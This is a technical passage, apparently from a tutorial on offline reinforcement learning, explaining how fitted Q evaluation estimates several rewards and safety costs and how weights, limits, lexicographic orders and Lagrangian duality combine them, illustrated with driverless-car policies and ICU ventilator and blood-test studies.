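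Another remedy is to keep the discount and tighten the limit. If no episode lasts longer than T steps, a discounted cost below dγ^(T−1) guarantees an undiscounted cost below d. In the two-step example, the tightened limit is 0.275 × 0.9 = 0.2475, and the policy correctly fails. The rule is too strict for a policy whose collisions all come on the first step, because it would reject a collision probability of 0.26, which is below the original limit. With episodes of several hundred steps, it would reject nearly every policy.

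The simple equation for merged scores also fails when signals have different discounts. With γ = 0.9 for the reward and γ = 1 for collisions, the score is 2.44 − 5 × 0.28 = 1.04, whereas a merged run gives 1.08 at γ = 0.9 and 1.2 at γ = 1. The separate estimates are still valid and can still be added, but a merged run with either discount doesn't give their sum.

### A horizon for each cost

Some rules cover a fixed period. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, studied automated lane changes on motorways, where a sensible rule might be fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. They point out that this is awkward to express through a discounted sum, because the designer has to choose a discount that covers about ten seconds and then find a penalty per lane change that adds up to the right total.

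They count the cost over the next H steps without a discount instead. The one-step cost J₁ is whatever the log records at that step. The cost over h steps is the cost now plus the cost over h − 1 steps from the next state:

J_h(s, a) = expected value of c + J_{h−1}(s′, π(s′))

For a fixed policy, FQE estimates the expected cost over H steps if it uses γ = 1, starts from zero and stops after exactly H passes. If the car makes one decision per second, ten passes give the expected number of lane changes in ten seconds. The sum can't grow without bound, because it has only H terms. Kalweit and colleagues trained one network to predict the cost for every horizon from 1 to H. Their policy was still changing as it learned, whereas FQE would hold it fixed.

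The result depends on which states we start from. Averaging J_H over the starting states covers only the first ten seconds of a drive. To check a rule that must hold for the whole drive, we have to repeat the calculation from the states the car would reach later. The log may contain few of those states if the evaluated policy drives differently from the one that produced the data.

### Networks, scales and rare events

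An evaluator using neural networks has to decide whether to estimate all the rewards and costs with one network. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Balanced*, a paper on learning policies for several objectives under safety constraints, train a separate Q-function for each objective and each constraint. The alternative is a network with shared lower layers and one output for each reward or cost. This takes less computation, and if the states are images, training on the frequent rewards and costs may give the shared layers features that also help to predict a rare cost.

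One signal can dominate the training of the shared layers. Gu and colleagues warn that when several objectives produce gradients of different sizes, the largest can dominate the update. Their warning is about policy updates, but squared errors have the same problem. In the racing game, the agent earns about 3.6 points for each of 281 pieces of track, or 1,000 for a full lap. An error of 5 per cent in a return of 1,000 adds 2,500 to the squared error, while predicting no collisions when the true probability is 0.3 adds 0.09. Training would almost entirely reduce the error in the return, and the safety estimate could stay poor for a long time without much effect on the overall loss.

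Dividing each signal by its typical size before training fixes the imbalance, and multiplying the final estimate by the same number restores the original units. Subtracting the mean, also common in machine learning, is riskier. If we subtract 0.1 from a cost at every step, the total falls more for a policy with long episodes than for one with short episodes, which changes the comparison between them.

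Rare 0/1 costs are difficult to estimate even with a separate network. If one transition in a thousand records a collision, a model that always predicts zero is useless but has a mean squared error of only 0.001 on the first pass. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. One more collision among the ten transitions from A would raise the estimated cost from 0.272 to 0.363.

Least squares can also predict a negative probability, which is an impossible value for this cost. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, note that ordinary least squares may work badly for binary outcomes and list logistic regression among the models their method allows. Logistic regression keeps predictions between 0 and 1. It suits FQE when an episode can contain at most one costly event, because every target then lies between 0 and 1 too. It doesn't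 suit a running count of brakes, which may reach fifty. Its fits also aren't linear in the targets, so the merged and separate scores will differ slightly.

### Costs added after the data were collected

FQE can use any signal that can be computed from the logged state, action and next state, so a cost doesn't always need to have been recorded at the time. Le and colleagues describe this as a way to learn counterfactually. The designer defines a new safety cost, computes it for every old transition, and asks how to avoid behaviour that the data contain. In the car experiment, the log came from about 1,500 episodes by an agent trained only to cover the track quickly. FQE could estimate two added costs from this log without any more driving. One cost was 1 whenever the logged action included braking, and the other was the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

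Sometimes the action alone determines the cost. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studies antibiotics for urinary tract infections, where one aim was to avoid broad-spectrum drugs because overuse breeds resistance. We already know which drugs are broad-spectrum, so we don't need patient data to estimate that cost. The problem in the paper had only one decision per patient. In a longer treatment, we would still know the cost of each prescription, but we would need FQE to estimate how many broad-spectrum prescriptions a policy would lead to.

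Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, used the records of 6,060 hospital admissions to study when to order blood tests, which help doctors but are expensive and uncomfortable and can contribute to anaemia. They computed three rewards and one cost from these records. A test earned one reward if a standard score of organ failure had just risen by at least two points, another if a treatment began in the next hour, and a third if the result was likely to differ from the last one. It also incurred a cost of exp(−Δ/6), where Δ is the number of hours since the previous test, so the cost falls from 0.85 after one hour to 0.02 after a day.

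The state has to contain whatever the new cost depends on. Cheng and colleagues included the hours since each test in the patient's state. Without them, the Q-function would have given the same value to a first test and a pointless repeat. Calculated signals can also introduce errors before FQE starts. The reward for an informative result relied on a statistical model's forecasts of the patient's blood values. Another reward credited a test when a treatment followed in the next hour, even if the doctors had already decided on that treatment. FQE would estimate the total of such a signal as accurately as any other, but it would not correct errors in the signal itself.

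### Why learning a policy is harder

This works only if the policy is held fixed. Suppose state B also offers a slow action that earns 1.8 and never causes a collision. FQI run on the reward alone picks the fast action, which earns 2. Run on collisions alone, with a minimum in place of the maximum, it picks the slow action, which causes 0 collisions. Combining these results with a penalty of five points per collision gives 2 − 5 × 0 = 2, but no action achieves that score, since the fast action scores 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 and the slow action scores 1.8.

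The separate runs estimated values for two different policies, so their results can't be added. With a penalty of λ per collision, the best score in B is the larger of 2 − 0.1λ and 1.8. It falls linearly until λ = 2 and then stays at 1.8, because the best action changes there.

In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) built an algorithm around these changes of direction. They applied it to the treatment of schizophrenia, where patients differ in how they weigh symptoms against weight gain and quality of life. The algorithm finds the best action for every possible set of weights, rather than asking for the weights and recommending one drug. A doctor can then see which preferences would justify each treatment, and whether a small change in those preferences would change the recommendation.

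In one published example, four actions have values of (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.2) on two rewards. If δ is the weight on the second reward and 1 − δ the weight on the first, the action worth (0.8, 0.2) is best for δ up to about 0.43, the one worth (0.5, 0.6) is best from there to 0.75, and the one worth (0.2, 0.7) is best above that. The action worth (0.3, 0.4) is never best. For a fixed patient state, the best value is always a piecewise linear function of δ, so the algorithm can store it exactly.

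Lizotte and Laber (2016) found that this approach discards actions too readily. For example, if two treatments are worth (1, 9) and (9, 1) and a moderate one is worth (4.9, 4.9), no weighted sum picks the moderate treatment, because one of the extremes always scores at least 5. Yet a patient might well prefer it. The 2012 method also assumes that preferences stay the same throughout treatment, although someone who has just experienced a drug's side effects may come to care about them more.

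Lizotte and Laber therefore replaced the weights with *Pareto dominance*. One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Their algorithm, a form of FQI with Pareto pruning, works backwards from the last decision, where it fits one regression per reward and removes the dominated actions. This usually leaves several actions. At earlier decisions, the target depends on which of the remaining actions the doctor will choose later. Once a particular way of choosing them is fixed, the target is the recorded rewards plus the list of values for that choice, as in vector-valued FQE.

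The main difficulty is the number of possible policies. If two actions remain in each of twenty states, there are about a million. Lizotte and Laber prove that their algorithm finds every policy that is optimal for some way of combining the rewards, while considering only a number of policies that grows polynomially with the size of the dataset. They also came to think that Pareto dominance removes too many treatments. It removes a treatment worth (4.6, 4.6) if another is worth (4.9, 4.9), even though the difference is small and a patient may be allergic to the better drug. They propose a looser rule that keeps treatments whose outcomes are nearly as good.

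Cheng and colleagues adapted Lizotte and Laber's method to ordering blood tests. Lizotte and Laber had tested it on a trial of antipsychotic drugs with few decision points, while an intensive-care admission has at least 24 hourly decisions. To keep the calculation manageable, Cheng and colleagues removed any action that another action beat on all four signals, then considered only policies that a tree-based classifier could represent. In most states, this still left a choice between ordering and not ordering a test. They ordered one only if ordering looked better on all four signals, with some slack on the cost. Since every test costs something, they would probably have ordered very few without the slack.

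The resulting policy recommended 12,358 white blood cell counts for the test patients, 44 per cent fewer than the 22,172 that doctors had ordered. Some of this reduction may come from how Cheng and colleagues counted recommendations. They had set the slack so that the number of recommendations roughly matched the number of real orders in the training data. In the test data, they counted only the first of any series of recommendations that had no doctor's order in between.

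They then estimated the policy's total on each of the four signals and found that it did better than the doctors on all of them, for all four blood tests. They used importance sampling with γ = 1, although they had trained the policy with γ = 0.9. They suspect that high variance affected their results for lactate, the test doctors ordered least often. Because the policy was already fixed, FQE could have estimated the four totals separately without importance weights.

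## How can separate estimates be combined into one decision?

Running FQE on every signal gives several estimates for each policy, and someone then has to choose one policy. Suppose a company has four policies for a driverless car and has estimated the expected reward, which is higher for faster trips, and the expected number of collisions for each. A collision ends the trip and the company set γ = 1 for the collision signal, so the expected number of collisions is the probability of a collision during a trip.

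| Policy | Expected reward | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0.30 |
| P2 | 6 | 0.10 |
| P3 | 5 | 0 |
| P4 | 5.5 | 0.20 |

P1 is fast and dangerous, while P3 is slow and never collides. P2 dominates P4 because it earns more and collides less often, so nobody who cares only about earnings and collisions should prefer P4. The choice among P1, P2 and P3 depends on the rule for combining the estimates. We treat the estimates as exact here, although a real policy with an estimate right at its limit could easily exceed that limit.

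### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives each policy the score reward − λ × collision probability. The decision-maker has to choose λ, the number of points of reward that offset one collision. At λ = 10, P1 scores highest with 7, and P2 and P3 both score 5. At λ = 20, P3 scores highest with 5, and P1 and P2 both score 4. The highest-scoring policy changes from P1 to P3 at λ = 5/0.3, or about 16.7.

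P2 is not the best choice at any weight λ, because it beats P3 only if λ is below 10 and beats P1 only if λ is above 20. Raising λ from 16.6 to 16.7 therefore switches the choice from P1 straight to P3 and lowers the collision probability from 0.30 to 0. Le and colleagues had a similar problem with their racing car, where driving fast conflicts with driving smoothly. They trained policies on weighted sums, using the weights their algorithm had found. These policies did well on the main objective but broke the constraints, and small changes in the weights had large effects on the results.

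P2 loses because it lies below the straight line from P3 to P1 when reward is plotted against collision probability. At a collision probability of 0.10, the line is at a reward of 6.67, but P2 earns only 6. A weighted sum can select only policies on the upper edge of the region that such lines enclose. *gTLO* (2022), which proposes a learning method for several objectives, describes this as a restriction to the convex regions of the *Pareto front*, the set of undominated policies. If P2 earned 7 instead of 6, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 15 and 20 would select it.

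Weights work best when the objectives share a unit. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give money as an example in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, but point out that most problems mix quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums are also sensitive to the scale of each reward. For example, if an engineer starts recording collisions per 100 trips but leaves the weight at 10, the winner changes from P1 to P3 even though the cars drive the same way as before.

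Some nonlinear scores can select P2. The Chebyshev rule measures how far each policy falls short of the best value of each objective, here a reward of 10 and no collisions. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If one collision counts as 20 points, the largest weighted shortfalls are 6 for P1, 4 for P2, 5 for P3 and 4.5 for P4, so P2 wins. Tercan and Prabhu note that such scores can select any undominated policy but are harder to specify. The company would have to explain, for instance, why only the larger of two shortfalls should count.

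### Limits

When using limits, the decision-maker chooses one objective to maximise, here the reward, and sets a maximum acceptable value for each of the others. The rule discards every policy that exceeds a limit and selects the remaining policy with the highest reward. A limit of 0.05 selects P3, 0.10 selects P2 and 0.30 selects P1. Any undominated policy can be selected by setting the limits to that policy's own values for the other objectives.

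The rule treats all policies within the limit as equally safe. It would still select P2 over P3 if P2's reward were only 5.01, which would mean one collision in ten trips for an extra 0.01 of reward. It would also reject a policy with a reward of 9 and a collision probability of 0.101, just over the limit.

It therefore helps to report what the company would gain or lose by moving the limit. Loosening it from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 4 points, or 20 points per extra collision. Tightening it to zero loses 1 point, or 10 points per collision avoided. P2 could not win under a weighted sum because the weight on collisions would have to be both above 20 and below 10. A board that sees these figures may decide that zero collisions are worth losing 1 point.

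### An order of priority

A decision-maker who would rather rank the objectives than assign them weights can use a *lexicographic order*. This compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. P3 is the best policy if safety is ranked first, and P1 is the best if reward is.

Estimates almost never tie exactly, so under a strict order the lower objectives rarely affect the choice. If FQE put one policy's collision probability at 0.0003 and another's at 0.0004, the first would be chosen even if the second earned twice the reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, allow a tolerance. They keep every policy whose value on the top objective is within ε₁ of the best, then keep those within ε₂ of the best remaining value on the next objective, and so on. With a tolerance of 0.10 on collisions,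 P2 and P3 remain after the first step, and P2 is chosen because it has the higher reward.

Unlike a limit, a tolerance is relative to the best available policy. Suppose icy roads add 0.15 to every collision probability. A limit of 0.10 now rejects all four policies, while a tolerance of 0.10 still selects P2, whose collision probability is now 0.25. Skalse and colleagues see this as an advantage for someone who wants a policy as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe a policy can be. A tolerance doesn't help a regulator whose limit applies in all weather.

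The learning algorithm in the same paper allows a loss up to the tolerance at every decision, and these losses can add up to the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per decision permits a total loss of 0.1 on the most important objective. Someone comparing finished policies can avoid this buildup by applying the tolerance once, to the estimate for the whole policy.

An agent that puts safety first may earn no reward for its task. Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms in a grid world where the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal quickly, received a penalty for entering unsafe squares, and moved in a random direction one time in ten. One of their algorithms was the safest tested but earned no reward, probably because staying away from the goal was safer than risking a random move into an unsafe square on the way. Two of their other algorithms earned the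 most reward and were about as safe as two of the competing methods, so the outcome also depends on how well the algorithm learns.

### Thresholds for "good enough"

A threshold is another way to create ties. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) describe a hungry ass between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, the food on the other may be stolen. Survival comes first, and preventing theft comes second. If eating more always counted as better, thefts would matter only when two policies led the ass to eat exactly the same amount. So they cap the eating score at the amount the ass needs to stay alive. All policies that reach this amount tie, and the one with the fewest thefts is chosen.

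Tercan and Prabhu state the rule for K objectives, where higher values are better. The decision-maker ranks the objectives and sets a threshold τᵢ for each one except the last. We replace each value uᵢ with min(uᵢ, τᵢ), which removes credit for exceeding the threshold, and leave the last value unchanged. One policy ranks above another if it is better on the first objective where the resulting values differ. For a cost c with limit d, we use max(c, d) instead. With d = 0.10, the collision figures become 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. P2 and P3 tie for the lowest value, and the rule selects P2 because it has the higher reward.

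If some policy meets every threshold, the ranking has no effect and the result is the same as with ordinary limits. Suppose instead that some policies meet the limits on collisions and lateness, but none also meets the limit on fuel. The thresholded order then drops the fuel limit and keeps the other two, whereas a company using ordinary limits would learn only that no policy qualifies.

Learning a policy under this rule is difficult because the Bellman equation that Q-learning relies on no longer holds. Tercan and Prabhu show that existing algorithms can fail to reach the goal. Comparing finished policies avoids this problem because FQE estimates each objective in full and we apply the thresholds afterwards.

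Applying the thresholds before averaging can make us reject a policy that meets them. Gábor and colleagues cap the values inside the recursion to get an equation that a learning algorithm can solve, and they show that the result is only a lower bound. Suppose a policy must provide 10 units of food on average, and the next state is worth 20 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 10, so the policy meets the requirement. If we cap the 20 at 10 before averaging, we get 5 and wrongly reject the policy.

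### The undominated set

An evaluator can also discard the dominated policies and report the rest, which here means dropping P4 and showing the company P1, P2 and P3. The decision-maker only has to specify beforehand whether higher or lower is better for each number, but still has to choose a policy afterwards. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) add that someone who keeps the whole set can switch to another policy when preferences change, without further training.

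The set of undominated policies can become too large to help with the decision. If 100 policies had independent random scores, about 5 would be undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Real objectives often conflict, which makes the set larger still.

In 2012, Lizotte and colleagues kept only the treatments that were best for some weighting of the objectives. Doing the same with policies here would give a shorter list but leave out P2.

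### When no policy is good enough

Now suppose the company finds a software fault in P2 and P3 and withdraws them. The rules that agreed on P2 no longer agree.

| Rule | Choice from all four | Choice from P1 and P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 | P1 | P1 |
| Weight of 20 | P3 | P1 |
| Limit of 0.10 | P2 | Neither |
| Safety first, no tolerance | P3 | P4 |
| Safety first, tolerance of 0.10 | P2 | P1 |
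| Safety first, threshold of 0.10 | P2 | P4 |
| Undominated set | P1, P2, P3 | P1, P4 |

Only the limit rules out both policies. The tolerance now selects P1, because its collision probability of 0.30 is just within 0.10 of the lowest available, 0.20. The threshold selects P4, the safer of the two, although both are over the limit. Choosing the safer policy is reasonable for a hospital that has to treat its patients somehow, but not for a company that could keep its cars off the road.

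Skalse and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated junction with dense traffic. All the algorithms they tested collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward. They describe this as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic algorithms moved on to the second objective when the first proved too hard. In a deployment decision, such a failure on the first objective would be a reason to stop.

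The company can prevent this by adding "don't drive" to the table, with a reward of 0 and a collision probability of 0. All three safety-first rules then select "don't drive" over P1 and P4, but the weights of 10 and 20 still select P1.

### When a weight and a limit agree

People often use weights and limits interchangeably. They train a policy with a penalty, check its cost, and raise the penalty until the cost is within the limit. In the table, this method goes from P1 to P3 and skips P2, the best policy within a limit of 0.10.

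Proposition 2.1 of Le and colleagues gives conditions under which the two approaches match. It says that for any positive weights there are limits, and for any limits there are weights, such that both problems have the same optimal solutions. It makes three assumptions:

- The set of policies is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members.
- Some policy is strictly below every limit. This is *Slater's condition*.
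- The limits matter, so that removing them would allow a better result on the main objective.

Converting a weight to a limit needs none of these assumptions. If the limit is set at the cost of the policy with the highest weighted score, that policy also earns the most reward within the limit. Any policy that earned more reward without exceeding that cost would have a higher weighted score, so the first policy could not have had the highest. For example, a weight of 10 selects P1, and so does a limit of 0.30.

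Going from a limit to a weight requires more work. The usual tool is the *Lagrangian*, which charges a price λ for each unit over the limit and gives a credit at the same rate for staying under it:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J₁(π) − d)

The weight λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. For any policy within the limit, L is at least as large as the reward, because the term in brackets is zero or negative. The highest L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the limit, and we choose λ to make this bound as low as possible.

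With d = 0.10, L is 10 − 0.2λ for P1, 6 for P2, 5 + 0.1λ for P3 and 5.5 − 0.1λ for P4. The maximum of L over the four policies is smallest at λ = 16.7, where P1 and P3 both reach 6.67. The best permitted policy, P2, has a value of 6, and the difference of 0.67 is the *duality gap*. Since the maximum is never below 6.67, no weight λ gives P2 the highest L.

Convexity removes the gap. If the company runs P1 in a third of its trips and P3 in the rest, it earns (10 + 5 + 5)/3 = 6.67 with a collision probability of 0.10. This mixture reaches the upper bound, so it is optimal both for the limit of 0.10 and for the weight of 16.7. However, P1, P3 and all mixtures of the two have the same score, 5, at that weight. The proof shows only that the best policy within the limit is among the best for the weight, so the company still needs the limit to find the right mixture.

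Slater's condition fails when no policy can do better than the limit, as with a limit of zero collisions. Suppose the company could choose any collision probability p and earn a reward of 5 + 10√p, so that even a small risk adds a lot of reward. With a weight λ on collisions, the best choice is p = 25/λ², so a weight of 50 gives a collision probability of 0.01 and a weight of 100 gives 0.0025. No finite weight reduces the probability to zero, but imposing a limit of zero does.

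A weight and a limit that select the same policy from one set may select different policies when the set changes. Suppose engineers add a policy with a reward of 12 and a collision probability of 0.40. With a weight of 10, the new policy is selected because it scores 8 against 7 for P1, but with a limit of 0.30, P1 is still selected. A company that converted its safety limit into a weight would therefore have to repeat the conversion after each such change.

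### Running a mixture

In Le and colleagues' mixtures, one policy is drawn at the start of each episode and followed to the end. The mixture's expected reward and costs are then averages of the separate policies' values, so evaluating it doesn't require running FQE again. Averaging doesn't work if the car redraws its policy at every step, because it might enter a bend at P1's speed and then steer as P3 would, which neither policy's estimates cover.

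By these estimates, mixing policies makes P2 unnecessary. Running P1 on a third of trips earns more than P2 with the same collision probability, while running it on a fifth earns 6, the same as P2, and lowers the collision probability to 0.06.

But the passengers in the P1 trips face a risk of 0.30. In 300 trips, the company would expect 30 collisions under either P2 or the one-third mixture, but under the mixture all 30 would happen in the 100 trips that use P1. An insurer who pays for the total has no reason to object to the mixture, but it may not satisfy a limit meant to protect each passenger. The company could reply that everyone has the same risk, 0.10, before the draw. After the draw, though, it knows which passengers face the higher risk and still sends them out. If it used P1 only for airport trips, the same people would bear that risk every time.

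Le and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a single policy can take the one in the mixture with the best FQE estimates. This works only if the mixture contains a good policy. Their algorithm generates candidates by optimising weighted sums, adjusting the weights as it goes. With the four policies here, it would find only P1 and P3, so the company would end up with P3 and a reward of 5, although P2 is within the limit and has a reward of 6.

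### Averages and single episodes

All these rules take expected totals as their input. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two criteria. For the *scalarised expected return*, we average the totals over episodes and then apply a utility function u, which turns the list of averages into one number. For the *expected scalarised return*, we apply u to each episode's totals and then average the results. They recommend the first if we care about the average outcome over many episodes, and the second if we care about how each episode turns out.

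Both criteria give the same answer for a weighted sum, but not for most other functions. Suppose the mining company that could send its workers to dig exploratory tunnels has promised its customers 90 units a year. Each unit earns 1 million, and a breach of contract costs 40 million in penalties and lost reputation. The usual operations yield 95 units every year, while digging yields either 180 or 20 with equal probability. Digging averages 100 units, which is above 90, so a utility function applied to the average includes no penalty and ranks digging higher. But digging would breach the contracts in half of all years, so its expected utility is 100 − 20 = 80 million, less than the 95 million from the usual operations.

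Running FQE separately for each signal provides only the inputs for the scalarised expected return. It leaves out, among other things, how the signals vary together. Suppose the car company sets a trip's utility equal to its reward if it ends safely and to zero if it ends in a collision. P2 has an average reward of 6 and a collision probability of 0.10. If the trips with collisions earned no reward, the expected utility is 6. If they were the fastest trips and earned 12 each, it is 6 − 0.1 × 12 = 4.8. The FQE estimates of average reward and collision probability are the same in both cases.

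One remedy is to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes. Another is to change the problem that FQE solves. Vamplew and colleagues mention that learning algorithms may need a state that includes the rewards received so far, and the same idea works for evaluation. We add the running totals to the state and set every reward to zero except the last, which we set to u of the final totals. With γ = 1, ordinary FQE then estimates the expected utility. The drawbacks are that the log may cover the larger state less well and that every new utility function requires a new run.

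### A selection rule for ventilator settings

Researchers who select policies with FQE often have to weigh its estimate against how far they can trust it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues treat this as a problem with two objectives, where a policy learned from logged data should earn a high return and stay close to the data. They show that existing learning algorithms usually combine these objectives in a weighted sum, and say that no single weight tends to work best for all tasks.

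Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) used a cut-off instead in *IntelliLung*. They trained policies to recommend six mechanical ventilator settings for patients in intensive care. Their data came from three public hospital databases in Europe and the United States, and covered 12,572 adult patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. They kept 20 per cent of the data for testing.

Their reward for each hour was the sum of three parts:

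- **Safe ranges.** This part is between 0 and 1 and gives the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood pH and heart rate, that are within a safe range. Blood pH has twice the weight of heart rate.
- **Time penalty.** The policy loses 1 for every hour on the ventilator, so that it can't gain by prolonging treatment.
- **Ventilator-free days.** This part rewards days off the ventilator in roughly the first month, and stops counting if the patient dies or needs the ventilator again.

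The weight on ventilator-free days was hard to set. When the team gave this part of the reward only at the end of treatment, a high weight made the safe ranges irrelevant, while a low one had little influence on early decisions. They got a better balance by giving it every hour.

To measure how well the data covered a policy, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate how likely each combination of patient state and ventilator settings was in the records. A policy's coverage score is the average log-likelihood of the settings it would choose, so a higher score means the policy stays closer to what doctors did. For each learning algorithm, they kept the 10 per cent of checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) with the best coverage, then chose the one with the highest FQE estimate.

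| Policy | Coverage score | FQE estimate of the return |
|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| Doctors | not scored | −8.83 |

All three learned policies have better estimates than the doctors, but the better the estimate, the worse the coverage, so none of the three dominates another. Yousuf and colleagues think doctors are most likely to adopt HybridIQL, because it differs least from what they already do. The team therefore used the formal rule to choose a checkpoint for each algorithm, and their own judgement to compare the algorithms.

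The cut-off is relative, like the tolerance in a lexicographic order. One in ten of an algorithm's checkpoints passes even if the data cover all of them badly, which is how a policy with a score of −38.13 passed. A fixed minimum of, say, −10 would have left only HybridIQL, but such a number is hard to choose because few people have an intuition for log-likelihoods. Simple charts don't help much either. The overall spread of air volumes per breath looked similar for the doctors and the learned policies, but for individual patients' states, the coverage scores for this setting were −11.77 for HybridIQL and −167.77 for HybridEDAC.

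The rule protects against unreliable estimates but doesn't prevent a bad trade-off within the reward. All three parts of the reward enter one FQE estimate, so a policy could offset more hours of unsafe blood pH by removing the ventilator earlier. With a separate FQE run for each part, the hospital could have limited the unsafe hours and maximised ventilator-free days within that limit.

For FactoredCQL, which chooses from a fixed list of settings, the team also allowed only the 1,870 combinations that appeared in the records, out of 26,880 possible ones. This limit needed no estimate. It excludes combinations that doctors avoid because they are dangerous, such as a very small breath with very little oxygen, but it still allows any dangerous combination that a doctor used.

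The team had good reason to be wary of the FQE estimates. When they tried to compare several ways of converting these fixed settings back into exact values, FQE greatly overestimated the results or diverged for all but one. They want prospective and randomised trials to check any benefit, and planned a study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland.

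## What makes an estimated safety cost wrong?

The ventilator team knew that some of its FQE estimates were useless because they had diverged. Smaller errors are harder to notice. If a car company limits the collision probability to 0.10, and FQE estimates 0.09 for a policy whose true probability is 0.11, the company could put an unsafe car on the road. The FQE output would not show the error.

### The error bound

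Le and colleagues prove a bound on this error, their Theorem 4.2. They state it for their main cost, but it holds for any cost that lies between 0 and a maximum c̄ at each step. Let J_c(π) be the policy's true expected cumulative cost and Ĵ_c(π) the FQE estimate after K passes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ_c(π) − J_c(π)| ≤ γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × [√β(2e + ε) + 2γ^(K/2)c̄/(1 − γ)^(1/2)].

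The number β measures coverage. For each number of steps m, we find the largest ratio between how often a policy could reach a state and action after m steps and how often the log contains them. β is a weighted average of these ratios over all m. Le and colleagues let the policy change at every step in whatever way makes this ratio largest, so β can be much larger than the ratio for the evaluated policy alone. It stays moderate if the log is varied enough. For example, if no state can become more than 5 times as common as it is in the log, and the behaviour policy takes every action more than one time in 20, then β is at most 100, and the bound multiplies the errors in the round brackets by at most 10.

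But β can also be enormous. Le and colleagues mention the "combination lock", a chain of states where one action leads forward and any other leads back to the start. With two actions and twenty steps, a behaviour policy that chooses at random reaches the end about once in a million attempts. If the evaluated policy always takes the forward action and the chain ends in something harmful, a log of ordinary size contains no record of that harm.

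Each function in the class produces a target, and the function-class error e is the largest error that remains when the class fits each of these targets as closely as it can. This error is zero if the class is Bellman complete, and more data doesn't reduce it.

The sample error ε shrinks with more data. The number of logged transitions needed is roughly proportional to c̄⁴/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. A more flexible function class also needs more transitions. For common neural networks, flexibility depends mostly on the number of weights times the number of layers, so a larger network may reduce e but needs more data to reach the same ε.

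The last term covers unfinished passes. It falls as K grows, and coverage doesn't affect it.

### Tight limits

The factor in front of the brackets is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 995 at γ = 0.99, partly because each pass builds on the one before. If every pass makes the estimate too low by the same small amount, the total error approaches 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, or 10 times at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. The theorem's factor is larger than this by about 3 times at γ = 0.9 and 10 times at γ = 0.99.

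Suppose the company wants a guarantee that the error is at most 0.01. Assume also that coverage is perfect (β = 1), the class is complete, and there have been enough passes to ignore the last term. Then ε must be about 0.00033 at γ = 0.9, so 1/ε² is 9 million. At γ = 0.99, 1/ε² is about 10 billion. The required number of transitions is 1/ε² multiplied by several other terms and an unspecified constant. Raising β from 1 to 100 makes the required number at least 100 times larger.

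Function-class error is an even bigger problem, because no amount of data removes it. An e of 0.001 adds 0.06 to the bound at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. An error of 2 might be acceptable when counting the number of times a car brakes, since the discounted total can reach 100. But a collision that ends the episode contributes at most 1 to the discounted total, so an error bound of 2 is useless for collisions.

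These are worst-case bounds, so the actual error can be much smaller. The theorem has to hold for every problem that meets its assumptions, including ones where all the errors have the same sign and fall on the states that the policy visits most. For example, with γ = 0.9, c̄ = 1 and fifty passes, the term for unfinished passes adds 13.6 to the bound, although no cumulative cost can exceed 10. If we start from zero and the regressions are exact, stopping after fifty passes causes an error of at most about 0.05.

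Le and colleagues also tested FQE on constraint costs, estimating the cost of one policy in each of two environments. They used random subsets of 10 to 100 per cent of the logged transitions, with 30 trials for each size. In the FrozenLake grid world, where the full log had 5,000 episodes, FQE converged to the true cost and did about as well as the best alternatives. In the car game, with images as states and about 94,000 transitions, it was much more accurate than importance sampling and two doubly robust methods. Testing one policy per environment can't show how often FQE would misjudge whether a policy meets a tight limit, but the errors were far below the worst case.

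In practice, we can't calculate the bound, because e is generally impossible to estimate. The theorem is more useful as a guide to where errors come from.

### What rewards and costs have in common

If the evaluated policy often brakes on ice and the log contains almost no braking on ice, the log has little relevant data for any objective or safety cost. The errors can still differ in size, since extrapolating from dry roads might give a decent estimate of travel time and a very poor one of collisions. An evaluator who finds poor coverage should therefore distrust all the estimates, even if the reward estimate later turns out to be right.

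How well the function class fits depends partly on the signal. For linear functions of fixed features, Bellman completeness has two requirements. First, the class must be able to represent the expected immediate cost. Second, averaging any function in the class over the next state and the policy's next action must give a function in the class. Only the first requirement depends on the cost, so with the same features, the second is met either for every signal or for none.

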